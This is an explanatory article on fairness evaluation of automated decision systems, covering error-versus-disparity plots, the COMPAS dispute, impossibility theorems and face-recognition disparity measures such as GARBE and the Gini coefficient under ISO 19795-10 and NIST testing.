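# Accuracy and group parity in fairness evaluation: plotting total error against group disparity

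## What a plot of error against group disparity shows

An error-disparity plot compares automated systems that make decisions about people, such as a loan screener, a face matcher or a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Each system is one point. The horizontal axis shows total error, the share of all cases the system gets wrong across all groups. The vertical axis shows group disparity, or gap, which is how much an outcome or an error rate differs between groups of people, such as men and women. Lower is better on both axes, so good systems lie toward the bottom left. A candidate is anything an evaluator plots on the chart, whether a finished product, a trained model or one setting of a model.

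The second axis shows group disparity, which the overall error rate can hide. A system that errs on 6% of cases overall may err on 20% of cases in a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) trace the argument over statistical definitions of fairness to the educational and employment tests of the 1960s and 1970s. In computer science, Kamiran and Calders (2011) worked on an early form of the problem behind the plot in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They looked for ways to train a system on records that reflect past discrimination so that it is as accurate as possible without repeating the discrimination in its predictions.

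### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most of these systems compute a score for each case and output "yes" if the score is above a threshold. "Yes" may mean "match", "approve" or "high risk", so it can be good or bad for the person. The true answer becomes known later, when the borrower repays or defaults, or the defendant is or isn't arrested again. A false positive is a yes when the true answer was no, and a false negative is a no when the true answer was yes.

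The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people whose true outcome is no. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number whose true outcome is yes, and the true positive rate is whatever remains of 100%. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true. These quantities fix the group's overall error rate:

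error rate = *p* × (false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate)

An evaluator works all of this out separately for each group. The trouble starts with deciding which of the numbers ought to match.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

Y is the true outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), Ŷ is the system's decision, S is its score, and A and B are two groups. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of group A that receives a yes.

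**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Statistical parity is practical because an evaluator can check it without knowing anybody's true outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The first is that a lender could approve reliable borrowers in group A and unreliable ones in group B and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched. The second is that a perfectly accurate predictor fails the check when base rates differ between the groups.

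**Equalized odds** is what they proposed instead. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

A perfect predictor passes this test. Keeping only the condition for y = 1 gives a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. Checking either criterion requires a reliable record of true outcomes, which is often missing. In criminal justice, for example, arrests are used as a proxy for crimes.

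**Calibration** concerns the score rather than the decision. Among cases scored 70%, about 70% should turn out true, in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

If this fails, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, so a judge or doctor who reads it has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group.

A cruder standard, equality of accuracy, requires the same overall error rate in each group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists it alongside the others. It needs only one number per group, which makes it useful for illustration, but it can miss a lot, as the best-known case in the field shows.

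### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by the company Northpointe, that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American newsroom ProPublica, argued that it was biased against black defendants. The analysis behind the story, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used records from Broward County, Florida. The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked whom the police arrested again within two years. Their counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give the following rates. (Gaps come from the unrounded figures.)

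| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% | 24 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 21 |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 20 |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% | 4 |
| Overall error rate | 36% | 33% | 3 |

ProPublica pointed to the second and third rows. Northpointe pointed to the fourth, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Black and white defendants labeled "higher risk" reoffended at about the same rate. On a plot whose vertical axis was the gap in overall error, COMPAS would have looked nearly equal for the two groups, with a gap of 3 points, because its errors ran in opposite directions for the two groups and almost cancelled.

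ProPublica and Northpointe were counting the same people but dividing by different totals. COMPAS wrongly rated 805 black defendants higher risk, which is 45% of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 it rated higher risk. For white defendants, the 349 false positives are 23% of those who did not reoffend and 41% of those rated higher risk. Black defendants fare much worse on the first measure, and white defendants fare slightly worse on the second. The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself mistakenly described the 45% as a share of black defendants rated higher risk in its published answer to Northpointe.

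That answer was about whose viewpoint counts. A judge reading the label wants to know how often it is right, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being labelled dangerous anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would choose the fairness criterion according to the use: equal false positive rates where the decision is detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold.

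ProPublica's data contained an error, but correcting it does not vindicate either side. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had built its two-year dataset incorrectly, which put the reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error distorts the fourth row of the table but has little effect on the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy.

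### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Could a better tool have satisfied everyone? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it could not, short of special cases, using one line of algebra. In any group, with PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

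Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. With the base rates in the Broward data, 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rates are 42% and 26%. This calculation uses only the base rate, PPV and FNR, not the design of the tool. If the base rates differ and the PPVs match, then the false positive rates or the false negative rates must differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the narrow exceptions as equal base rates or a tool that produces no false positives.

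The gap affects people even though it follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between the groups is the false positive gap multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those penalties are a year apart, the 21-point gap in the table amounts to about two and a half months.

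Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for scores before a threshold is applied. They required calibration within each group and "balance", meaning that people with the same true outcome should receive the same average score in every group.

If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let x be the average score of people whose true outcome is no, and y that of people whose true outcome is yes. Then

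(1 − *p*)x + *p*y = *p*

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so the equation has to hold for two different values of *p* at once. Rearranged, the equation is x = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − y). It can hold for two different base rates only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. So calibration and balance can hold together only when the base rates are equal or the tool never errs. Asking for approximate fairness doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

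Demographic parity does not avoid this problem. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a score with the same distribution in both groups cannot be calibrated in both. Such a score can satisfy the score version of equalized odds, which requires the same distribution in both groups within each outcome class, only if it carries no information about the outcome. They also prove more generally that if the groups' data differ, then for any finite list of such tests the groups pass, there is a further test they would fail.

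The amount of unfairness that must remain depends on the score's accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for a score calibrated over the whole population, the weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between them equals its mean squared error times a number that depends only on the population. That number is one group's share of the people whose true outcome is yes, minus its share of those whose true outcome is no. In ProPublica's sample of black and white defendants, black defendants are 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, so the number is about 0.12. Adjusting a score without changing its squared error can therefore only shift unfairness from one form to another, while reducing the error reduces the total. However, the terms can be positive or negative, so biases in opposite directions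 can offset each other, and a small total does not guarantee that each term is small.

An operator can keep a calibrated score and still reach equalized odds by setting a different threshold for each group. This is a form of post-processing, which means changing a trained model's decisions without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this, in some cases by randomizing between thresholds. The score still means the same thing for everyone, but two people with the same score may receive different decisions because they belong to different groups.

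An evaluator must therefore choose a disparity measure before drawing the plot. The example below uses the crudest one, the difference in overall error rate, to make the plot's geometry easy to see.

### Five candidates on one plot

Take 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and five imaginary candidates.

| Candidate | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Total error | Gap, in points |
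|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 15 |
| C2 | 7% | 12% | 7.5% | 5 |
| C3 | 9% | 12% | 9.3% | 3 |
| C4 | 8% | 16% | 8.8% | 8 |
| C5 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Total error is the share of all people that a classifier gets wrong. C1 gets 45 people wrong in group A and 20 in group B, so its total error is 65 out of 1,000.

One candidate dominates another when it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. C2 dominates C4 because it has a lower total error (7.5% versus 8.8%) and a smaller gap (5 points versus 8). Someone who cares only about these two quantities has no reason to choose C4 over C2, however they weigh them. C3 has a smaller gap than C4 but a higher total error, so it does not dominate C4.

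The other four candidates make up the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. In order of increasing total error they are C1, C2, C3 and C5, and their gaps fall from 15 points to 5, 3 and 0. Among these four, a smaller gap always comes with more total error. Being on the frontier is weak evidence that a candidate is a good choice. C3, for instance, makes as many errors in group B as C2 does and more in group A, so its smaller gap is a case of levelling down, which makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

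Plotting error against disparity saves work when there are many candidates. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) plots 126 face recognition algorithms, using error rates published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The horizontal axis is the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm rejects, and the vertical axis is an index of how unevenly errors fall across eight demographic groups. Nine algorithms lie on the frontier, so a buyer could discard the other 117. The most accurate of the nine rejected about 0.22% of same-person pairs but had the worst index score of the nine, about 0.54. Another rejected about 0.38% and scored about 0.37.

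A frontier of error against disparity slopes downward by definition. The candidate with the lowest error has the largest gap, because any candidate with both a higher error and a larger gap would be excluded from the frontier. The slope therefore doesn't show whether accuracy in face recognition comes at the expense of equality.

### Why the most accurate candidate can be the least equal

C1 has the lowest total error of the five and the largest gap. The definition of a frontier explains part of this, but not how a candidate that fails one in five members of group B came to have the best average. The explanation is the mix of people. Group A supplies nine tenths of the cases, so

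total error = 0.9 × (error rate in A) + 0.1 × (error rate in B)

and one percentage point in A counts for as much as nine points in B. Moving from C1 to C2 spares 8 people in group B, cutting that group's error rate from 20% to 12%. It also adds 18 errors in group A. The total gets worse by 10 people.

The frontier also depends on the mix of groups in the test population. If the same candidates are tested on 500 people from each group, C1's total error is 12.5% and C2's is 9.5%. C2 also has the smaller gap, so it dominates C1, and the candidate that looked most accurate under the earlier mix drops off the frontier. The two have equal total error when group B makes up 20% of the population, and above that share C2 is better on both measures. An evaluator who reports C1 as "the most accurate" should therefore also report how large each group was.

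### Why a gap needs the error beside it

C5 is on the frontier only because its gap is zero, and no candidate can have a smaller one. It is wrong about three people in ten. If 30% of each group had a true outcome of yes, a system that predicted no for everyone, without using any information about individual cases, would have the same error and gap as C5.

Useless systems can easily achieve parity under other measures too. Hardt and colleagues point out that a predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies equalized odds. Howard and colleagues give an example from face recognition. If a system declares every pair of faces a non-match, every group has a false match rate (the share of different-person pairs accepted) of 0% and a false non-match rate of 100%, so the groups are perfectly equal but the system can't verify anyone.

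Anyone who reports a gap should therefore report the total error too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) similarly argues that, in studies of fairness interventions, a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It reports several disparity measures, along with the loss of accuracy where that is available. In ProPublica's sample of black and white defendants from Broward County, rating everyone as low risk reduces the gaps in false positive and false negative rates from about 20 points each to zero, but raises total error from 35% to 47%.

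## Choosing a disparity measure and plotting finished systems

With two groups, the disparity is the difference between their rates. But face recognition tests sort people by sex, region of birth and sometimes age, which can produce eight groups or fifty. To plot a system on the vertical axis, the evaluator then needs a disparity measure, a formula that combines all the groups' rates into one number. Reasonable measures rank the same systems differently, so the choice of measure partly determines the result.

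### Difference, ratio, worst group and dispersion

Suppose a face matcher's false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs it wrongly rejects, is 1%, 1%, 2% and 4% in four groups. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 3 percentage points, and their ratio is 4. An evaluator can also report the highest rate alone, 4%, as the worst-group error.

All of these leave out the groups in the middle. A measure of dispersion uses every group, and the usual one in face recognition is the Gini coefficient, which economists have long used for inequality of income. For n groups with rates x₁ to xₙ and mean rate x̄,

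G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The double sum adds the differences between all pairs of groups, counting each pair twice. Here it comes to 20 and the mean is 2, so G = 4/3 × 20/64, or 0.42. A value of 0 means every group has the same rate, and 1 means one group has all the errors. Another common measure divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates (the nth root of their product).

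The table compares this matcher with two others, one with a tenth of its error rate in every group and one with an error rate five percentage points higher in every group.

| Rates in the four groups | Difference, in points | Ratio | Worst group | Highest over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 4% | 3 | 4 | 4% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4% | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
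| 6, 6, 7, 9% | 3 | 1.5 | 9% | 1.3 | 0.12 |

The second matcher is far better than the first for everyone, but its ratio and Gini are the same. The third is worse than the first for everyone, but its Gini is less than a third as large. On a plot of total error against Gini, the third would lie well to the right of the first but also below it, so the first would not dominate it, as it would if the plot used the difference instead.

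Neither the difference nor the ratio suits every purpose. If each wrongful rejection delays a traveller by ten minutes, the difference is more useful because it gives the number of extra delays, three per hundred people. When errors are very rare, the difference can look negligible even though the disparity is serious. False match rates of 0.001% and 0.01% differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but in any one comparison a person in the second group is ten times as likely to be wrongly matched to somebody else.

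The Gini can also fall when more groups do badly. It is 0.43 for error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 4%, but 0.23 for rates of 1, 4, 4 and 4%. The second system fails more people, but its Gini is lower because most of its groups are equally badly off.

Worst-group error avoids these problems because it improves only when the worst-off group does better. If it replaces the gap on the vertical axis, only two of the previous section's five imaginary candidates remain on the frontier, C1 with a worst-group error of 20% and C2 with 12%. C3 has the same worst-group error as C2 but a higher total error, so C2 dominates it. C5, which was on the frontier because its 30% error rate in both groups left no gap, also drops off. However, worst-group error doesn't measure equality. A system with equal error rates in all groups can have the same worst-group error as one that does badly on a single group, and only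 the total error distinguishes them.

### FDR, IR and GARBE

Face matchers make two kinds of error, and operators nearly always set the threshold to make false matches much rarer than false non-matches. A single disparity measure therefore has to combine gaps of very different sizes. Researchers proposed three ways to do this between 2020 and 2022.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in *Fairness in Biometrics*. They wanted one figure that covered both kinds of error, which reports by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had discussed separately. They used differences because a ratio is undefined when some group has no errors. Scientists at NIST responded in March 2021 with the Inequity Rate (IR), which uses ratios. Howard and colleagues then proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), which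 they put on the vertical axis of their plot of 126 algorithms.

Let FMR be the false match rate, FNMR the false non-match rate, and α the weight given to false matches, between 0 and 1. Each highest or lowest rate is the rate for a single group, and all groups use the same threshold.

FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

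GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

Take the first matcher from the table, with false non-match rates of 1, 1, 2 and 4%, and give it false match rates of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01%. With equal weights, α = 0.5:

FDR = 1 − (0.5 × 0.00009 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 0.985

IR = √10 × √4 = 6.3

GARBE = 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.54

The three numbers have different scales. The FDR runs from 0, the worst possible, to 1, perfect equality. The IR is 1 at perfect equality and has no upper limit. GARBE runs from 0, perfect equality, to 1, the worst case. This matcher therefore looks nearly fair on the FDR but halfway to the worst case on GARBE.

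If the worst-served group's false match rate rises tenfold, to 0.1%, the IR goes from 6.3 to 20 and GARBE from 0.54 to 0.69, but the FDR is still 0.985 to three decimal places. False matches are so rare that even a large disparity in them adds almost nothing to a sum in which the other term is 3 percentage points. In the original example, the two kinds of error contribute equally to the FDR only when α is about 0.997.

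### Howard and colleagues' audit of the measures

Howard and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens with real systems. They copied error rates by hand from a 2019 NIST report on demographic effects, which had a chart for each of 126 algorithms. The photographs were US police mugshots, and the eight groups were based on race and sex labels that officers had assigned. Each algorithm had one threshold, which gave a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 in a single demographic group.

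They set three criteria for a usable measure. Both kinds of error should contribute to it in an intuitive way at realistic error rates and ordinary weights. It should have recognizable reference points, most simply a minimum and a maximum. Evaluators should also be able to compute it when a group has no errors, which happens more often as groups get smaller.

| Measure | Values for the 126 algorithms, equal weights | Criteria it fails |
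|---|---|---|
| FDR | over 95% of them between 0.9 and 1 | intuitive contributions |
| IR | 2.4 to 26.4 | reference points, zero errors |
| GARBE | 0.165 to 0.618 | none |

In these data, false matches made up more than half of the typical FDR penalty only once α reached 0.99. A buyer who set α at 0.9 to put false matches first would still have ranked the algorithms mostly by their false non-matches. The IR handles the two scales well, but it divides by the lowest rate, so it is undefined if any group has no errors. GARBE's two terms were similar in size, with medians of 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches.

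GARBE's perfect record is less impressive because its inventors also wrote the criteria. Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024) offer some outside support in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*. They applied the same criteria to five systems that verify speakers by voice, using speakers of nine nationalities. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they could compute the IR for only one of the five. FDR values clustered between 0.82 and 1, while GARBE ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 as they varied the weight. But each nationality had only 2,208 different-speaker pairs, or about two false matches on average, so chance alone could have produced the zeros that made the IR impossible to compute, and collecting more pairs would have made those zeros less likely.

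GARBE has weaknesses of its own. It is undefined if every group has zero errors of one kind, because the mean in the denominator is then zero. Like the Gini, it doesn't reflect the overall level of error. Howard and colleagues also warned that the choice of groups can change it. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini is 0.25, but merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, and the Gini falls to 0. Howard and colleagues recommended that evaluators specify the groups and their sizes whenever they report the measure.

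That example uses error counts, but GARBE uses error rates, which create a different risk. Suppose three groups of equal size have error rates of 5%, 5% and 10%. Merging the two 5% groups leaves rates of 5% and 10%, and the Gini rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Merging one of the 5% groups with the 10% group leaves rates of 5% and 7.5%, and the Gini falls to 0.2. Someone could therefore improve the score by merging a badly served group with a well served one. Using a category such as "Asian" may have the same effect unintentionally.

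### From 126 algorithms to nine

Howard and colleagues weighted the two terms of GARBE equally in their plot. Six of the nine algorithms on the frontier wrongly reject fewer than 1% of same-person pairs. These six range from didiglobalface-001, with a GARBE of 0.54, to intellifusion-001, with a GARBE of 0.37, the two algorithms described in the previous section. In 100,000 genuine attempts, the first would wrongly reject 220 and the second 380. The other three on the frontier reject more than 1%, and one of them has the lowest GARBE of all 126 algorithms, 0.165. A buyer who wants a GARBE much below 0.37 must therefore accept well over twice as many wrongful rejections as intellifusion-001 produces.

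The paper leaves system designers to decide whether a GARBE that is 0.17 lower is worth 160 more rejections. They would struggle to decide from the plot, because a GARBE of 0.37 can be the average of 0.74 and 0 or of 0.37 and 0.37. In the first case, one kind of error falls very unevenly across the groups and the other perfectly evenly. A designer who worries about wrongful arrests would need to know which kind is uneven, and how many errors the index is based on.

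The horizontal axis is also incomplete. Howard and colleagues describe it as overall performance, but it counts only false non-matches. Since each threshold fixed the false match rate in one demographic group, two algorithms could falsely match people in the other seven groups at very different rates and still have the same horizontal position. GARBE would reflect only how unevenly those false matches were distributed across groups, so an algorithm with many of them in every group could look good on both axes.

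How much this matters depends on the use. At a border gate, the system compares a traveller with one passport photo, so at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 an impostor rarely succeeds. A police force that searches a photo against 100,000 portraits at the same rate should expect about one false match whenever the person is not in the database.

The plot also shows each algorithm at only one threshold. A stricter threshold would lower an algorithm's false match rate, raise its false non-match rate and change both Gini terms, so an algorithm that missed the frontier at one threshold might reach it at another. Discarding 117 algorithms is sound only for an operator whose threshold, population and weights resemble those of the test.

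Reproducing the plot requires the standard definition of the Pareto frontier, because the formula printed in the paper would give an empty frontier. That formula calls an algorithm Pareto efficient if it is strictly better than every other algorithm on both measures. At most one algorithm could meet that condition, and here none does, because the algorithm with the fewest false non-matches has the highest GARBE of the nine. The paper also calls an algorithm "weakly" efficient if it meets one half of the condition. That would apply to didiglobalface-001, yet the plot's caption reports no weakly efficient algorithms. The figure itself follows the standard definition, so only the printed formula is wrong.

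### One threshold for all groups

All three measures use the groups' rates at a common threshold. Many papers on face recognition instead give each group the threshold that maximizes its own accuracy and then compare the accuracies. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, report such figures for comparison with older methods, but they call the results overly optimistic and strongly discourage the practice. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel had already made the same objection, adding that separate thresholds in a working system would treat people differently by group and might require another classifier, with its own errors, to guess each person's group. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives the practical reason for a single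 threshold: a system usually cannot adjust to whoever is in the photo.

The distortion can be large. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked AI models that accept both images and text to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two faces belonged to the same person. One test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, has 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs for each of four ethnic groups. The most accurate model was FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had tuned for faces. When each group has its own threshold, set where its two error rates are equal, FaceLLM-8B's false match rates run from 21% for Asian faces to 35% for African faces, a gap of 14 points. With one threshold for everyone, the gap between the best and worst groups is 48 points.

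A common threshold has its own drawback. At the strict settings operators use, an accurate system makes very few errors, and those few may come from blurred or badly lit photos and have little to do with demographic group. Some researchers therefore compare the groups' whole distributions of similarity scores. One such measure, the Distribution Fairness Index, calculates how far each group's distribution departs from the average of all groups. Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, found that this index often missed disparities in very accurate systems. Errors occur in the tails of the distributions, where photos of different people score unusually high or photos of the same person score unusually low, and the tails have little effect on a comparison of whole distributions.

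Their alternative, the Comprehensive Equity Index (CEI), gives the tails more weight. It treats same-person and different-person scores separately. For each, the evaluator cuts every group's distribution into a tail and a centre and computes

Sᵢ = w₁ × KL(tail of group i, average tail) + w₂ × KL(centre of group i, average centre)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. With K groups, the version that looks at the worst case is

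CEI = 1 − (highest Sᵢ) / log₂K

Another version averages the Sᵢ. In both versions, a value of 1 means the groups' distributions are identical. Solano and colleagues favoured a cut at the 95th percentile with a weight of 0.8 on the tail. They also offered an automated version that places the cut a set number of standard deviations from the mean, though that number must still be chosen by hand.

In their experiments, which included deliberately biased models, the CEI picked up disparities that earlier measures missed. That makes it useful to a developer who doesn't yet know where customers will set the threshold. It is harder to use for choosing a product, since a CEI of 0.9 can't be converted into a number of people the system turns away or mistakes for somebody else. An operator who knows the threshold can count those people directly.

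### When measures disagree about the same systems

Öztürk and colleagues also computed four disparity measures on the false match rates of the same models, so their results can show how the choice of measure affects a frontier. They started with nine models and dropped one that gave only two different scores. The table shows four of the remaining eight models on IJB-C, a larger benchmark, with the gaps between four ethnic groups. Each model's threshold is set where its false match and false non-match rates are equal, so its total error equals that shared rate regardless of the mix of matching and non-matching pairs.

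| Model | Total error | Difference, in points | Ratio | Highest over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 5.1 | 1.81 | 1.30 | 0.133 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.059 |

If the vertical axis is the difference, FaceLLM-8B is best on both axes and is the only model on the frontier. If it is the ratio or the Gini, the frontier has three models: FaceLLM-8B, Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-2B. If it is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, Qwen2.5-VL-7B replaces Qwen2-VL-2B. FaceLLM-8B or Idefics3-8B dominates each of the other four models under every measure. So from the same data, one evaluator would tell a buyer that accuracy and parity do not conflict, while another would offer a choice of three models, one of which is wrong a third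 of the time.

Qwen2-VL-2B does well on relative measures because it is bad at the task. As Öztürk and colleagues point out, a model that can barely tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs makes similar numbers of errors in every group. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the model with the lowest Gini, 0.020, had an error rate of 49%, close to guessing.

Stricter thresholds made the ratio between ethnic groups infinite for every model that could reach a false match rate of 0.1% on IJB-C, because some group had almost no false matches. Two of those models had a Gini of 0.75, which is the highest possible value for four groups under Öztürk and colleagues' formula because it leaves out the factor n/(n − 1). In both models, then, one group had all the false matches. Howard and colleagues' formula would give 1.

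The test set also affected which group had the highest error rate. On IJB-C, it was white people in five of the eight models. On Racial Faces in the Wild, it was African people in all eight.

Other recent work reaches a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, proposed an index of how much disparity measures conflict and reported high values for two face recognition models. But Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L and so on), so the results are not evidence about demographic groups. At the one threshold with figures by group, the four groups rank in the same order on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Some of the reported conflict may exist only because high accuracy is good and high error is bad. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*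 summarizes a comparison of 19 measures, in which different measures led to different conclusions and the right measure depended on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports the same research as showing that no single measure is reliable. Fime sells testing services, so it has some interest in presenting the matter as complicated, though the figures from Öztürk and colleagues support the same conclusion.

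The same doubt applies to the horizontal axis. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compared two face matchers, ArcFace and FaceNet. FaceNet had the larger area under the curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, but ArcFace accepted more same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Each result held in practically all of the resampled data sets, so sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. A border agency would never use most of the thresholds that the area under the curve covers, so it should plot the error at the threshold it uses.

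### The ISO standard and NIST's results

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 has settled some of these questions for biometric systems since 2024. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) described the draft, which used differences or ratios to compare two groups. For more than two, it used the Gini coefficient and the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. It treated false matches and false non-matches separately. Aggregate measures, which combine the two kinds of error into one number, were "now deprecated". These include the FDR and the IR, and also GARBE, which Howard and colleagues had published the same year.

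NIST's slides list the Gini and the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean as mandatory in the final text of the standard, while Öztürk and colleagues write that the standard doesn't prescribe a single fairness score. Both can be right if an evaluator must report the two measures for each kind of error but need not combine them into one score. Linghu and colleagues add that the standard recommends one threshold for all groups.

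An evaluator who follows the standard therefore has at least two gaps to plot and needs a second chart or a third axis. This makes the choice harder because fewer algorithms can be ruled out. Any algorithm on a frontier of error against GARBE stays on the frontier when GARBE's two Gini terms get separate axes, and others may join it. But the buyer learns which kind of error is unevenly spread across groups.

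The gap between groups is much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. In July 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the highest false non-match rate was between 1 and 2 times the geometric mean for almost all algorithms, while the highest false match rate was from about 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean. The vendor Corsight announced that it had achieved equal false match rates between black and white test groups for both sexes, but across all of NIST's groups, its highest false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean.

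NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page for its continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, gives different causes for group gaps in false non-matches and in false matches. False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height gives a bad angle on very tall or very short people. An operator may be able to shrink that gap with better cameras, without changing the algorithm. False match gaps appear even with excellent photographs, for example when the training images included too few people from some group.

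The page has tables of false matches and false non-matches for algorithms that compare two photographs, last updated in March 2025. They show the ratio, the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini side by side. The two tables come from different tests. For false matches, NIST compares good portraits across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003. For false non-matches, it compares airport photos with portraits, groups people by region only, and uses a threshold that gives a false match rate of 0.00001. Plotting an algorithm's false match Gini from one table against its false non-match rate from the other would therefore combine two thresholds and two sets of photographs in a single point.

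NIST also tests searches of one photo against a large gallery. In its slides, one algorithm produces false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate is more than 3 times that of East European women. NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery. It holds 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 East European and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If nearly all false matches occur within a person's own group, dividing by group size lowers the first algorithm's ratio for East Asian women to about 60 and raises its ratio for West African women to about 50. After this adjustment, the algorithm appears to serve the two groups almost equally badly.

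Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that different algorithms now lead NIST's benchmarks for comparing two photographs but that the disparities between groups remain.

### What to report with the plot

To interpret a plot of finished systems, a reader needs to know how the evaluator made it. The report should name the groups and explain who assigned people to them. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity in its gallery test, while police officers supplied the mugshot labels, so "East Asian" may cover different people in different studies. The report should also give the number of people and comparisons in each group, because a gap based on a handful of errors may be due to chance.

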